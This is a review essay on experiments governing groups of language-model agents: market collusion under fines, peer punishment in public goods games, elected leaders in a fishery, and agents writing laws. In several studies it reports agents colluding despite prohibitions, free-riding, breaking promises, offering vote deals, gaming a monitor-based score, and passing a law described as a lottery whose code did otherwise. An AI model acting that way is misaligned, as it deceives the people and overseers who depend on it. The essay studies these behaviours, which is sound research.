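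The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and paired each model with itself and with each of the others. Every agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit, a record of up to 30 past rounds and its own notes. One condition had no rules. In another, the prompt prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting supply, and warned that someone might monitor the firm's decisions, but there was no penalty for a breach. In the last condition, a governance graph applied warnings, fines and suspensions, and each firm received a notice every round about its standing and how to recover it.

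The collusion score ranges from 0 to 4. It combines how far one firm dominates each product with how far each firm concentrates on a single product, both relative to the competitive outcome. Each condition had 90 runs.

| Condition | Mean collusion score | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 71.1% of runs | 50.0% of runs |
| Rules in the prompt only | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
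| Governance graph | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The prompt lowered the mean score for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. The graph lowered the score in all six pairings. If the graph made no difference, all six scores would move in the same direction by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

The graph reduced collusion but did not fully deter it. The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one such action. The fine schedule helps explain why deterrence was incomplete. Dividing the market fully gains a firm about 356 a round, while the lowest fine is 630, which is 35 per cent of a profit of 1,800. Leaving suspension aside, this fine deters a firm only if the chance of paying it is above 0.56. At the top rate of 100 per cent, which applies after repeated offences, a chance of 0.2 is enough.

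It is less clear that the fines caused the improvement. The notices also included advice to "diversify across commodities" and avoid dividing the market, repeated every round alongside the firm's own record. The prompt-only condition used one fixed text without this feedback. The whole package outperformed a general prohibition, but no condition in the main comparison included the notices without the fines, so the result cannot separate the effect of the fines from that of the repeated advice and feedback.

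The score can also miss harmful collusion. Suppose both firms make 30 units of each product. Each product then sells for 70, the same price as under complete division, and each firm earns 1,500, which is more than the competitive 1,444. But neither firm dominates a product or specialises, so the collusion score, which the researchers used to measure success, is 0. The Oracle might still have opened a case, because it also watched for firms whose outputs stayed suspiciously similar. The score also uses the same measures of concentration and specialisation that the Oracle monitored, so firms could improve it by satisfying the Oracle. Profits were about 16 per cent lower under the graph than with no rules, but the paper attributes this partly to the fines, so it is weak evidence that customers paid less.

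The designers of the graph also ran the test. They tuned its settings in trial runs on the same kind of market, fixed them, and then reported results from new runs. This reduces the risk of reporting settings that worked by luck, but it cannot show that they would work elsewhere. The market had only two firms, which could not talk to each other, and the models were fast, inexpensive ones from 2025. Stronger models might find loopholes that these did not.

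### Who writes the graph?

The theoretical paper claims that institutions become relatively easier to verify as populations grow. Among 1,000 agents, 499,500 pairs might interact badly, but a designer has to verify the graph only once and then track 1,000 standings. The claim is right about the graph but too optimistic about monitoring, because an Oracle has to compare sellers with one another to find price-fixing, and the number of possible cartels grows much faster than the number of sellers.

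Putting the rules in one public file also gives power to whoever writes it. In the experiment, each manifest has a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so a marketplace could not secretly change the threshold from 70 to 80. But it could announce a new version, and if it also sold licences, it might choose thresholds that caught its rivals. The experimental paper leaves rules for safely changing the institution to future research.

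*AgentCity* responds to this concentration of power by having agents make the laws, software carry them out and people adjudicate. Suppose its agents take on a job such as translating a manual. An agent proposes how to split the work, and the proposal goes to a vote if it has at least five sponsors. If it passes, a program checks it against the constitution, and another agent turns it into a smart contract, a program that runs automatically. Agents then bid for the tasks. Before anyone evaluates the work, the winning agent must submit a fingerprint of its activity record, so it cannot rewrite the record later. A monitoring program can freeze a suspicious agent, and a panel of at least five people decides what happens next.

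The panel can take money from a deposit that the agent's owner lodged in advance. In *AgentCity*, a deposit deters a breach if the chance of detection, multiplied by the deposit and by the share of it that a breach forfeits, exceeds what the agent could gain. If the agent could divert $30 of the $1,000, the detection chance is 0.2 and a breach forfeits half the deposit, the deposit must exceed $300. The owner cannot recover the money by deleting the agent, which solves one problem with ordinary fines. But honest owners must also tie up more than $300 to take part in a $1,000 job.

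The separation between the branches is incomplete. People write the constitution and the procedures, and the agents cannot amend either. Agents decide what work to do but not how the system evaluates them. Four system-provided clerk agents register identities, run debates, brief voters on the evidence and write the contracts. *AgentCity* assumes all four are trustworthy and does not analyse what would happen if someone corrupted them. A corrupted clerk could sway a vote by giving voters misleading evidence. Before a contract takes effect, an automatic check covers budgets, required capabilities, the separation of the branches and the order of tasks. Agents that agreed to share out the work at inflated prices could still pass this check if they stayed within the budget.

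*AgentCity* estimates that bribing enough of the panel would cost 67 to 80 per cent of the value of the job, and concludes that bribery would be irrational. But it could still be rational for a briber with more at stake than the job, such as a competitor that wants the project to fail. The paper also concedes that agents who coordinate only on the most important votes may escape detection indefinitely, and that the design has no defence if hostile agents hold a majority and the panel is also compromised. The checks also cost money. Under the default settings, the system would pay out $98,700 a month and take in $51,000, so people would have to adjust its fees or rewards.

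No results are available to address these doubts. The published design includes 40 runs with 200 agents each, comparing no governance, rules in prompts, rules in contracts and the full system, with 23 hypotheses fixed in advance. The runs would test the contrast between prompts and enforcement on a much larger population than the two-firm market. When the design was published, the experiments were still in progress, and only pilots with five agents and mock contracts were complete. The planned runs also replace the human panel with a program that follows fixed decision rules, so even full results would not show whether real people would judge well or refuse a bribe.

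## Do rewards and punishments keep agents cooperating?

Under a governance graph, a program carries out punishments. In many human groups, the members punish one another instead. Economists have studied this by adding a punishment stage to the public goods game. After each round, players see what the others contributed and can pay to reduce someone's earnings, typically by 3 tokens for every token they spend.

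In the four-player game described earlier, a free-rider among three full contributors ends a round with 44 tokens, compared with 32 if it had contributed too. If each contributor spends 2 tokens on punishment, the free-rider loses 18 and ends with 26, so it would have done better by contributing. But the contributors drop from 24 tokens to 22, and each of them could save 2 tokens by leaving the punishment to the others. If players cared only about their own tokens, nobody would punish, so nobody would have reason to fear punishment.

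People in public goods games do punish each other, and this usually raises contributions. Without punishment, players typically contribute about half of their tokens at first and less in later rounds. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites experiments by Ernst Fehr, Simon Gächter and others in which the option to punish raised the average final-round contribution from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens out of 20. The effect varies between societies, because in some, players often punish the people who contribute most.

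### Agents that can choose a group with sanctions

People also come to prefer groups that can punish. When Gürerk and colleagues let participants choose between a group with sanctions and one without, many avoided the group with sanctions at first, but most eventually moved to it.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave language models the same choice. Seven agents, all running on the same model, played 15 rounds. Each round, every agent joined one of the two groups and chose how many of its 20 tokens to put in that group's pot. In the group with sanctions, members could then spend up to 20 more tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so none could build a reputation.

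| Players | Mean contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% by the end | Near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
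| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. All five contributed less than the four conventional models, and an o1-mini agent explained that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". But the paper's title overstates the result. At medium effort, o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions and never free-rode, and its average contribution rose with the effort setting. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini only once each, and the other models five times each.

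These models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested three reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, in different games. They weighed a partner's strategy more heavily than non-reasoning models did. In a game where cooperating was also the most profitable choice, they always cooperated, while the non-reasoning models sometimes did not. So reasoning may make a model follow incentives more closely, whether or not those incentives favor cooperation. A large and reliable fine might then work better on reasoning models than on others.

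*Corrupted by Reasoning* cannot show whether sanctions caused the cooperation, because the agents chose their own groups. The conventional models also punished very little, so fear of punishment, rewards or a habit of generosity could each explain their contributions. Their preference for rewards had an advantage, because a reward only moves a token from one member to another, while a token spent on punishment leaves the group 4 tokens poorer. The o3-mini agents at high effort contributed 12.57 tokens on average but earned only 36.95 a round. Punishment is the most likely reason they earned less than the 40 tokens each would have received if nobody had contributed, rewarded or punished.

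### Adding punishment to a fixed group

Teo removed the choice of group and compared games with and without a punishment stage. Groups of four agents played ten rounds under the same rules as the human experiments. The agents ran on Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Punishment had raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the agents' by between 0.25 and 2.32.

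Differences in how much each group contributed without punishment explain part of this gap. People contributed only 3.0 of 20 tokens in the last round without punishment, so they could have added up to 17. Agents on the model with 7 billion parameters already contributed 15.56 and could have added at most 4.44. In general, the agents' contributions held steady or rose over the ten rounds, so they did not show the decline that punishment prevents among people. But agents on the largest model could have added about 12 tokens, and they still ended at 7.50 with punishment, compared with 8.01 without it.

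The agents also often punished the wrong members. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, and only the largest model clearly directed punishment at low contributors. Among people, this pattern can arise when free-riders retaliate against the contributors who punished them. Teo found almost no sign of this. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. At two of those three sizes, agents already punished high contributors in the first round, before there was any punishment to retaliate against.

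However, the agents may not have known that anyone had punished them. The prompts in Teo's appendix list past contributions and earnings but not punishments received. If the agents saw nothing more, they could only infer a punishment from a fall in income, which could explain why they neither retaliated nor improved.

Teo also changed the name of the penalty while keeping its cost the same. The name seems to have mattered too, although Teo concluded that only the cost did. Agents on the 14-billion-parameter model contributed 10.70 tokens in the last round when the prompt called the penalty a "punishment" and 5.92 when it called it "points". This difference is more than twice the effect of adding the penalty at all. On the 7-billion model, agents contributed slightly more when there was a penalty called a "fee" than when there was no penalty. The study is a working draft, and its software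 counted any answer it could not read as zero punishment.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, punishment sometimes lowered final contributions, by as much as 53 per cent of the endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. Two models never punished, and their contributions did not change. This does not prove that heavy punishment caused the declines, since falling contributions may also have prompted more punishment.

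Peer punishment can succeed when a prompt tells agents how to use it. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, simulated diners who split a restaurant bill and could each order a cheap or an expensive meal. They gave each of eight agents a strategy, such as cooperating and punishing defectors, or defecting until someone punished it. When a penalty reduced the target's payoff by three or six times as much as the punisher's, the defectors died out. When the model set the penalties itself, the defectors took over. But a formula decided when agents switched to a more profitable strategy, so the six runs show that agents can carry out a punishment rule but provide little evidence about whether they would respond to one by themselves.

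### Generous examples

A group can also try to keep up cooperation by example. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put zero, one or two simple programs that always contributed everything into each group of ten. The other members, 972 agents across 108 games, ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. In half of the games, agents saw each member's contribution, and in the rest they saw only the average. The researchers told half of the groups that the game would last ten rounds and the others that it would continue indefinitely.

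Without the generous programs, agents began by contributing about 55 per cent of their wealth, and this share fell by about 3 percentage points a round. One generous program almost stopped the decline, and with two the share rose by about 1 point a round. Making individual contributions public had about the same effect as one generous program and costs much less. The paper gives no comparable figure for the time horizon.

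The researchers then moved each agent to a group of strangers for a single round, with no generous programs. Agents from generous groups did not contribute significantly more in this round than agents from ordinary groups, except that GPT-4.1 agents contributed more if they had played in public with two generous programs. Otherwise, contributions depended more on the model than on its history. Gemini agents stayed generous, while GPT-4.1 agents contributed little.

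Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents complied strategically without adopting a norm of cooperation. The evidence shows only that the effect ended once the agents no longer had generous examples to follow. The agents kept only a summary of their beliefs when they moved, so they had lost most of the experience that might have changed their conduct. The paper also reports that agents in generous groups contributed less relative to what they expected from others. But those others included the programs that gave everything, so an agent that matched the ordinary members would also have looked like a free-rider. On a marketplace, generous agents would probably have to stay for their example to work, and someone would have to keep paying for them.

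### The same totals from different behaviour

Even when agents reach the same level of cooperation as people, they may get there differently. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat a large human experiment in which each participant played a prisoner's dilemma with several neighbours in a network. They tried nine models and chose the one whose overall results best matched the human ones. Cooperation among its agents fell at first and then levelled off, as it did among people.

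Agents varied less in how often they cooperated than people did. On a regular grid of 625 players, people cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Agents averaged 29 per cent, with a standard deviation of 7 points. After defecting, agents on the grid also became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated, the opposite of the human pattern.

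The experiment had no punishment, but it is relevant to designing sanctions. Graduated sanctions suit a group in which most members comply and a few offend repeatedly. If all the agents behave in much the same way, a threshold for sanctions may apply to almost none of them or to almost all of them at once.

### Why the results differ

How much agents cooperate depends heavily on the model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models in 38 games and, by Teo's account, found that cooperation varied 48-fold between them. Most of the experiments on sanctions filled each group with copies of one model. According to *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), similar models cooperate more with each other, so these groups may have cooperated more than agents from different vendors would in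 a marketplace.

The studies also prompt their agents differently. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues avoided suggesting any goal, while *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) asked agents to consider whether punishment was worthwhile "to enforce cooperation". Smaller changes in wording can also matter. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested short behavioural rules in a public goods simulation, using four models and 268 combinations of model and wording. Different wordings of the same rule about disliking unequal outcomes could move the result in opposite directions. In another kind of punishment game, *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) found that agents without distinct personas punished every time, whereas people vary.

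It is also unclear whether losing tokens matters to an agent. Participants in economics experiments usually keep their earnings, but an agent's tokens are numbers in a prompt and have no use after the game. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists sanctions that do not depend on an agent valuing money, such as rejecting its output, making it less likely to win valuable transactions, or excluding it from the network. These sanctions limit the harm an agent can do even if it learns nothing from them.

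Peer punishment requires more of agents than automatic penalties do, because each member has to notice a breach, choose the right target and pay for the punishment. Agents also seem disinclined to design such a system. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated about rules for their group in 30 runs and never proposed that members pay to punish one another. When they proposed penalties, they wanted the simulation or an overseer to impose them.

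The governance graph in the Cournot market worked this way and reduced collusion, but in a different game with different models. A fair test would use the same game and the same fine, imposed once by the agents' peers and once by a program. Until someone runs that test, automatic penalties look safer, mainly because they don't let agents punish the most generous member on a whim.

### From tokens to real budgets

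Much of this research is about whether agents can stand in for people in social science. In a marketplace, agents need not behave like people as long as they respond to the rules. For marketplace operators, the games are most useful as a warning that a rule which works among people can fail or backfire among agents, and that a result for one model and prompt may not hold for another. Operators could use similar games to test their own rules before relying on them, with the models and instructions their traders use, several wordings of each notice, and versions with and without the fine.

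The games are much less useful for deciding how large a real fine should be. When a marketplace fines a deployed agent, the agent's operator loses the money and can rewrite the agent's instructions, cut its budget or switch it off. A fine could therefore work even if the model doesn't respond to it, provided the operator notices. An operator could also treat small fines as a cost of doing business. None of these experiments included operators who could react in these ways, and most lasted only ten or fifteen rounds.

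## Do leaders, reviewers and votes help agents govern themselves?

Groups of people usually keep order by appointing reviewers, electing leaders and passing laws, as well as by punishing one another. Four experiments from 2026 tested whether language-model agents did better with these institutions.

### Reviewers who can send work back

When agents share a single task, someone has to decide who plans, who checks and who does the work, even though there are no free-riders to punish. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) models this division of work on seven historical governments. Its system, SocialSystemArena, turns each government into a workflow that follows one of four patterns. In a chain, each agent does its part and passes the result to the next. A chain with review gates adds agents that can reject the work. In the parallel pattern, a coordinator splits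 the task among units that work at the same time, and a later stage combines their results. In the voting pattern, one agent makes a proposal and several others vote on it.

The design based on Tang China has one review stage, or gate. One agent drafts a plan, and a second approves it or sends it back for revision. Six "ministries" then carry out the approved plan in parallel. The design based on the US federal government has five gates, and a rejection at any of them ends the task. Fei and colleagues measure the amount of review by gate density, the share of stages that are gates. It is 1/6 (0.17) for the Tang design and 5/9 (0.56) for the US one.

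The study tested each design with three models on 23 short office tasks, such as drafting an email or summarising data, and gave partial credit for incomplete work.

| Design | Pattern | Gate density | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No institution | 0 | 31.1% | 21.7% | 63.8% |
| Qin-Han China | Chain | 0 | 79.5% | 30.2% | 65.3% |
| Soviet party-state | Chain | 0 | 61.6% | 8.7% | 63.4% |
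| Mongol Empire | Chain | 0 | 59.3% | 67.3% | 46.3% |
| Tang China | Chain with gates | 0.17 | 88.2% | 21.6% | 27.2% |
| US federal | Chain with gates | 0.56 | 43.0% | 13.0% | 51.1% |
| Edo Japan | Parallel | 0 | 83.7% | 12.3% | 87.7% |
| Athens | Voting | 0 | 68.4% | 12.9% | 57.9% |

The paper's headline claim is that the best and worst institutions differ by more than 57 percentage points on the same model. This holds for Kimi (58.6 points) and Gemini (60.5 points), but with MiniMax the difference is 45.2 points. The 57.1-point gap for MiniMax is between the Tang design and a single agent with no institution.

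The Tang design came first with MiniMax and last with Gemini. With Kimi, it failed because the reviewer kept rejecting plans, up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the limit of 32 steps without approval. Repeated rejections do not explain the failure with Gemini. Tasks there took 5.6 steps on average, slightly fewer than with MiniMax, but 15 tasks scored zero. The software has an optional limit on consecutive rejections, which would end the loops but would also let through plans the reviewer still considers faulty. The US design cannot loop, but one mistaken rejection loses the whole task.

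Fei and colleagues propose using gate density to predict the overhead of review. Their evidence is thin, because only two designs have gates, and the runaway loops occurred in the one with fewer gates. What happens after a rejection may matter more than the number of gates. Each score comes from a single run, and the designs also differ in the number of agents and the personas in their prompts, so the workflow alone may not explain the scores.

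The gaps shrank to between 8 and 12 points on a second set of 104 longer tasks. With MiniMax, the Tang design lost the large advantage it had on the short tasks, scoring 44.9 per cent against a single agent's 45.0.

### An elected leader without powers

Agents in a workflow want the same result, but in GovSim, the fishery simulation by Piatti and colleagues, each agent wants fish from a lake that all of them need. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim and named the result AgentElect.

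Eight agents, or 20 in some runs, share a lake for up to six cycles. The lake holds 100 units of fish, and whatever the agents leave grows by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to a maximum of 100. At the average factor of 2, eight agents can take 6.25 units each without depleting the lake, because the remaining 50 units double to 100.

Four of the agents are candidates whose prompts give them different characters. The altruist puts the group first even when it loses out itself, and the prosocial candidate wants everyone to do well, itself included. The individualist cares only about its own catch, while the competitive candidate also wants others to have less. Some runs change this mix to favour generous or selfish candidates. In each cycle, the candidates propose fishing policies, the other agents vote, and the candidate with the most votes becomes leader. Every agent then decides privately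 how much to catch. Only the leader sees the true catches, and it reports on them and opens a discussion. In half of the runs, the prompts allow agents to lie. The leader cannot punish anyone or enforce the policy.

Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leadership raised the total catch by 55.4 per cent and survival time by 128.6 per cent compared with having no leader. Their detailed results suggest smaller gains of about 43 per cent in catch and 58 per cent in survival time. The smaller figures come from averaging the reported means for eight combinations of model, group size and honesty setting, each with the same number of runs.

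The benefit of electing a leader also depended on how badly the group managed without one. Leaderless groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents emptied the lake in the first cycle, while groups with elections and honest prompts lasted 5.6 cycles on average. Leaderless groups of eight Gemini 2.5 Flash agents with honest prompts lasted 5.9 cycles. Elections did not make these groups last longer, but they raised the total catch from 114 to 213 units, because the leaderless agents had been taking much less than the lake could provide.

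It is unclear how much of this came from voting. The leaderless groups had only neutral agents, whereas the groups with elections always included prosocial candidates, and often altruists, who tended to fish modestly no matter who won. The groups with elections also included greedier candidates, so the comparison could overstate or understate the effect of voting. A cleaner test would keep the same eight agents and pick the leader at random.

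The leader's character had a clearer effect. A permanent prosocial leader sustained the lake for longer than elected leaders did on average in all eight combinations, while groups under a permanent competitive leader lasted between 1 and 1.5 cycles. A marketplace that knew which agent was trustworthy would therefore do better to appoint it than to hold an election. Elections are more useful when nobody knows whom to trust, because they give the group a chance to avoid a bad leader. The voters mostly chose altruistic or prosocial candidates, and competitive ones often received no votes. But with Gemini, individualists sometimes did well, especially when the prompts allowed lying.

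### A manager who can punish

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tests a leader who can punish and reward other agents. In its Hierarchical Game, five agents play a public goods game with 20 tokens each and a shared pot that is multiplied by 1.6. One of them, the manager, sees what each agent contributed, while the others see only the total. The manager can spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishments and another 10 on rewards, and each token spent takes 3 tokens from an agent or gives it 3. In most of the twelve experiments, agents could send public and private messages, and they voted for a manager every five rounds. The experiments varied the messages, the manager's pay and powers, and the mix of six models.

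Grok 3 agents contributed something in 16 per cent of decisions without a manager and in 100 per cent with one. But only the groups with a manager could talk. When Seyedin and colleagues allowed talk without a manager, Grok's rate rose from 4.5 to 95 per cent. Talk alone also raised Qwen Plus's rate from 0 to 62 per cent, compared with 56 to 76 per cent when it had a manager as well. Most of the improvement that the paper credits to enforcement could therefore have come from talk.

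Mixed groups test the manager's effect better, because their agents could talk whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, agents contributed in 99 to 100 per cent of decisions. Without one, the rate fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the five mixes that included Qwen and by 0.5 points in the mix that did not. A manager seems to help when a group contains a persistent free-rider, though it may rarely have to punish or reward anyone. In six further pairings, where one model managed four workers of another model, the published results show no punishments or rewards, yet workers contributed in at least 91 per cent of decisions.

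Managers were less successful at getting agents to keep their promises. Seyedin and colleagues counted a promise as broken when the contribution differed from the announced amount by more than 5 tokens or 25 per cent. Qwen broke 13.3 per cent of its promises across the experiments, far more than the other models, and continued to break them under managers. When punishments became anonymous, the share of broken promises rose from 0 to 2.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 4.3 per cent for Grok. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that these models become less honest when nobody can see who punishes whom. But the rises are small, each condition had at most five games, and results could vary widely between repeats. Gemini agents with no manager and no messages contributed in 96 per cent of decisions in one experiment and 55.5 per cent in another.

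Elections rarely removed a manager. In single-model groups, the first elected manager stayed in office through all 27 elections. In mixed groups, the incumbent lost 4 of 48 elections, with Claude and Grok taking turns as manager. Challengers split the opposing votes, so the incumbent could win without a majority. A run-off between the top two candidates would be an easy remedy to test.

This is weaker evidence of entrenched power than it sounds. When every agent runs on the same model, a new manager will probably govern much like the old one, and the agents' votes may not be independent. The mixed groups were already cooperating almost fully, so their voters had little reason to want a change.

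Paying the manager a salary of 5 tokens a round also led agents on more models to offer private deals, such as rewards in return for votes. Agents on five of the six models did so, compared with only two (Claude and Qwen) without the salary. Claude's rate rose slightly, from 20.0 to 23.8 offers per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round), while the rates for Gemini, DeepSeek V3 and Grok rose from zero to between 1.4 and 7.2. In one message counted as such an offer, an agent promised to reward agents who cooperate and asked for the recipient's vote, which would be ordinary campaigning in a human election. Agents kept only 18 per cent of the deals that the researchers could trace to the end.

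### Agents that write their own laws

A manager can decide whom to punish, but only within rules the researchers wrote. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents write the rules. This version of the fishery, GovSim-SelfGovern, has five agents and lasts 12 rounds. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings can't cover that.

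After fishing and discussion, any agent can propose a law as a short computer program. The law might limit catches, move money between accounts and a common treasury, or expel a member. The system first runs it on a copy of the game. If it breaks a basic constraint, such as by creating money from nothing, the proposer gets an error message and two chances to fix it. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every round until the agents repeal it. Agents therefore cannot exceed a catch limit once it passes, whereas in AgentElect they could ignore the winning policy.

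Rehm tested eight models at three levels of scarcity, with 40 runs in each condition. In the abundant lake, the agents need 35 units of fish a round and can sustainably catch 50. In the second lake, the sustainable catch falls to 32.5, so the group has to save some of the early surplus. In the third, which Rehm calls fatal, it falls to 28, enough for four agents. A run counted as a success if the group reached the last round and nobody starved.

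Under abundance, agents succeeded in 21 of 40 runs (52.5 per cent) without self-made laws and in 30 of 40 (75.0 per cent) with them. The difference is statistically significant by itself (p = 0.035) but not after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.211). In the second lake, the success rate was 5 per cent with or without laws. In the fatal lake, no runs succeeded without laws and one of 40 succeeded with them.

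Agents in the fatal lake proposed 118 bills whose list of effects named members to expel, but only two passed. Most were too drastic, because 91 would have expelled at least two members when losing one could have balanced supply and demand in a well-stocked lake. Agents also protected themselves. Without extended reasoning, they voted for their own bills 66 per cent of the time when the list named only others and 19 per cent when it named them. Almost all expulsion laws were impersonal, for example removing whoever had caught least, so an agent proposing one could not always foresee whom it would select.

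Voters were far more willing to expel a member later than immediately. Rehm took a law from one run and varied when it would take effect. Voters approved it 8.3 per cent of the time when it would expel a named member at once, and 54.7 per cent when it would do so only if the stock fell further. Two-thirds of their written reasons for the deferred version mentioned the removal, so they had not overlooked the clause. Adding a line that named the future victim reduced approval to 32.6 per cent, still well above the rate for immediate expulsion. A drafter could therefore pass a harsh rule by delaying its effects. The checking software could partly guard against this by simulating likely future conditions and showing voters who would lose.

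Rehm also tried three changes in the fatal lake. Letting agents reason at length before proposing and voting raised the success rate to 27.5 per cent, and all 11 successful groups expelled members. Starting the treasury with 100 units produced the same success rate, but ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. Those 100 units could feed the fifth agent for 14 rounds if the group passed a law to distribute them. Letting one agent make laws on its own raised the rate to 15 per cent, but that gain could be due to chance. An institution that distributes reserves may therefore avoid choices that voters handle badly, if someone supplies the reserves in time.

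### Four meanings of success

These experiments measure different things, so a gain in one does not imply a gain in another.

| Experiment | Main measure of success | An outcome that would still count |
|---|---|---|
| SocialSystemArena | Score on the assigned tasks | The reviewer approves everything unread |
| AgentElect | Total catch and cycles survived | One agent takes most of the fish |
| Hierarchical Game | Share of decisions with any contribution | Every agent gives 1 token out of 20 |
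| GovSim-SelfGovern | Twelve rounds with nobody starving | The group expels four of its five members |

The last outcome in the table occurred in the one successful run in the fatal lake, before any of the three changes. The agents passed a law that removed four members, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. The law was described as a fair lottery, but its code selected members by how long they had been in the game. The automatic check tested whether the law obeyed the game's constraints and could not compare the description with the code.

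Agents in the Hierarchical Game can have a perfect cooperation rate and still earn much less than they could. Claude agents with no manager and no messages had a perfect rate but contributed only 10 of their 20 tokens. Each earned 26 tokens a round, compared with the 32 they would have earned with full contributions.

AgentElect also measured equality, using an index where 1 means equal catches. Leaderless groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents scored 0.85 and destroyed the lake at once. With elections and honest prompts, equality fell to 0.70, but the lake nearly always lasted. Members of such a group might prefer the less equal result, though neither score measures whether they had a fair say in it.

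None of the main measures covers fair procedure, such as whether an accused member can answer or appeal. The closest evidence comes from ballots in which Rehm added different short notes to the same expulsion law. A note that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning lowered approval for removing another agent by 28 points, compared with 10 points for a note that the expelled agent would not survive. Stating a procedure can evidently influence votes, which is encouraging for anyone drafting a constitution for agents.

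Results with other notes show that an operator could easily decide its agent's vote. Under fatal scarcity, agents approved their own removal on 91 per cent of ballots when given a note about duty to the community, and on 2.5 per cent when given a note about self-interest. The duty note also included a promise that the group's survival would reward sacrifice, so the two notes differed in more than tone.

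### Which findings repeat across models?

One of the more consistent findings is that the leader's character matters. In AgentElect, competitive leaders ruined the fishery with all three models, at both group sizes and under both honesty settings. In the Hierarchical Game, public messages raised average contributions for all six models. Private messages alone were less reliable, and Gemini agents contributed less with them than with no messages. These results suggest that designers of an agent marketplace should provide a public message channel before considering a powerful manager.

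The voting biases in GovSim-SelfGovern also appeared in most models. Seven of the eight models approved the deferred expulsion more often than the immediate one, and in seven of the eight, agents were less likely to support a bill they had written when it would expel them. Both results come from five-agent groups in one fishery, so other researchers would need to replicate them in other settings before designers treat them as general.

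No workflow in SocialSystemArena was best for every model. Only the Qin-Han chain, which has no review gates, beat a single agent with all three models on both sets of tasks. Its smallest lead was 1.5 points. With MiniMax on the short tasks, it processed about nine times as much text as the single agent, so the extra computation may explain some of the benefit. With either Kimi or Gemini, a single agent beat five of the seven institutions on the short tasks.

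The effect of self-made laws also varied by model. In the abundant lake, five of the eight models had more successful runs with laws, two showed no change, and Mistral Small 4 fell from three successes in five runs to one. In the fatal lake, five models accounted for the 11 successes with extended reasoning, and three accounted for the 11 with a full treasury. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded under both conditions. Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded in all five runs with the treasury and in none with extended reasoning. With only five runs for each model, some of these differences may be due to chance. But if even part of the pattern is real, an institution could stop working when its members' operators switch to another model, even if its rules stay the same.

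## What happened when agents had a network of their own?

The fishery experiments used a handful of agents that researchers had set up. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, admits agents from the general public. It opened on January 28, 2026, and was still running in October. Its creator, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, had an AI assistant write all the code. The forum is modelled on Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down. People can read everything but are not supposed to take part directly.

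### Rules that members download

An owner adds Moltbook to the skills of an agent, which usually runs on OpenClaw, the framework that Ruan examined. The agent registers an account, and the owner claims it by email and with a post on X. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent then downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server at regular intervals and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The owner can still give the agent a character or tell it what to post.

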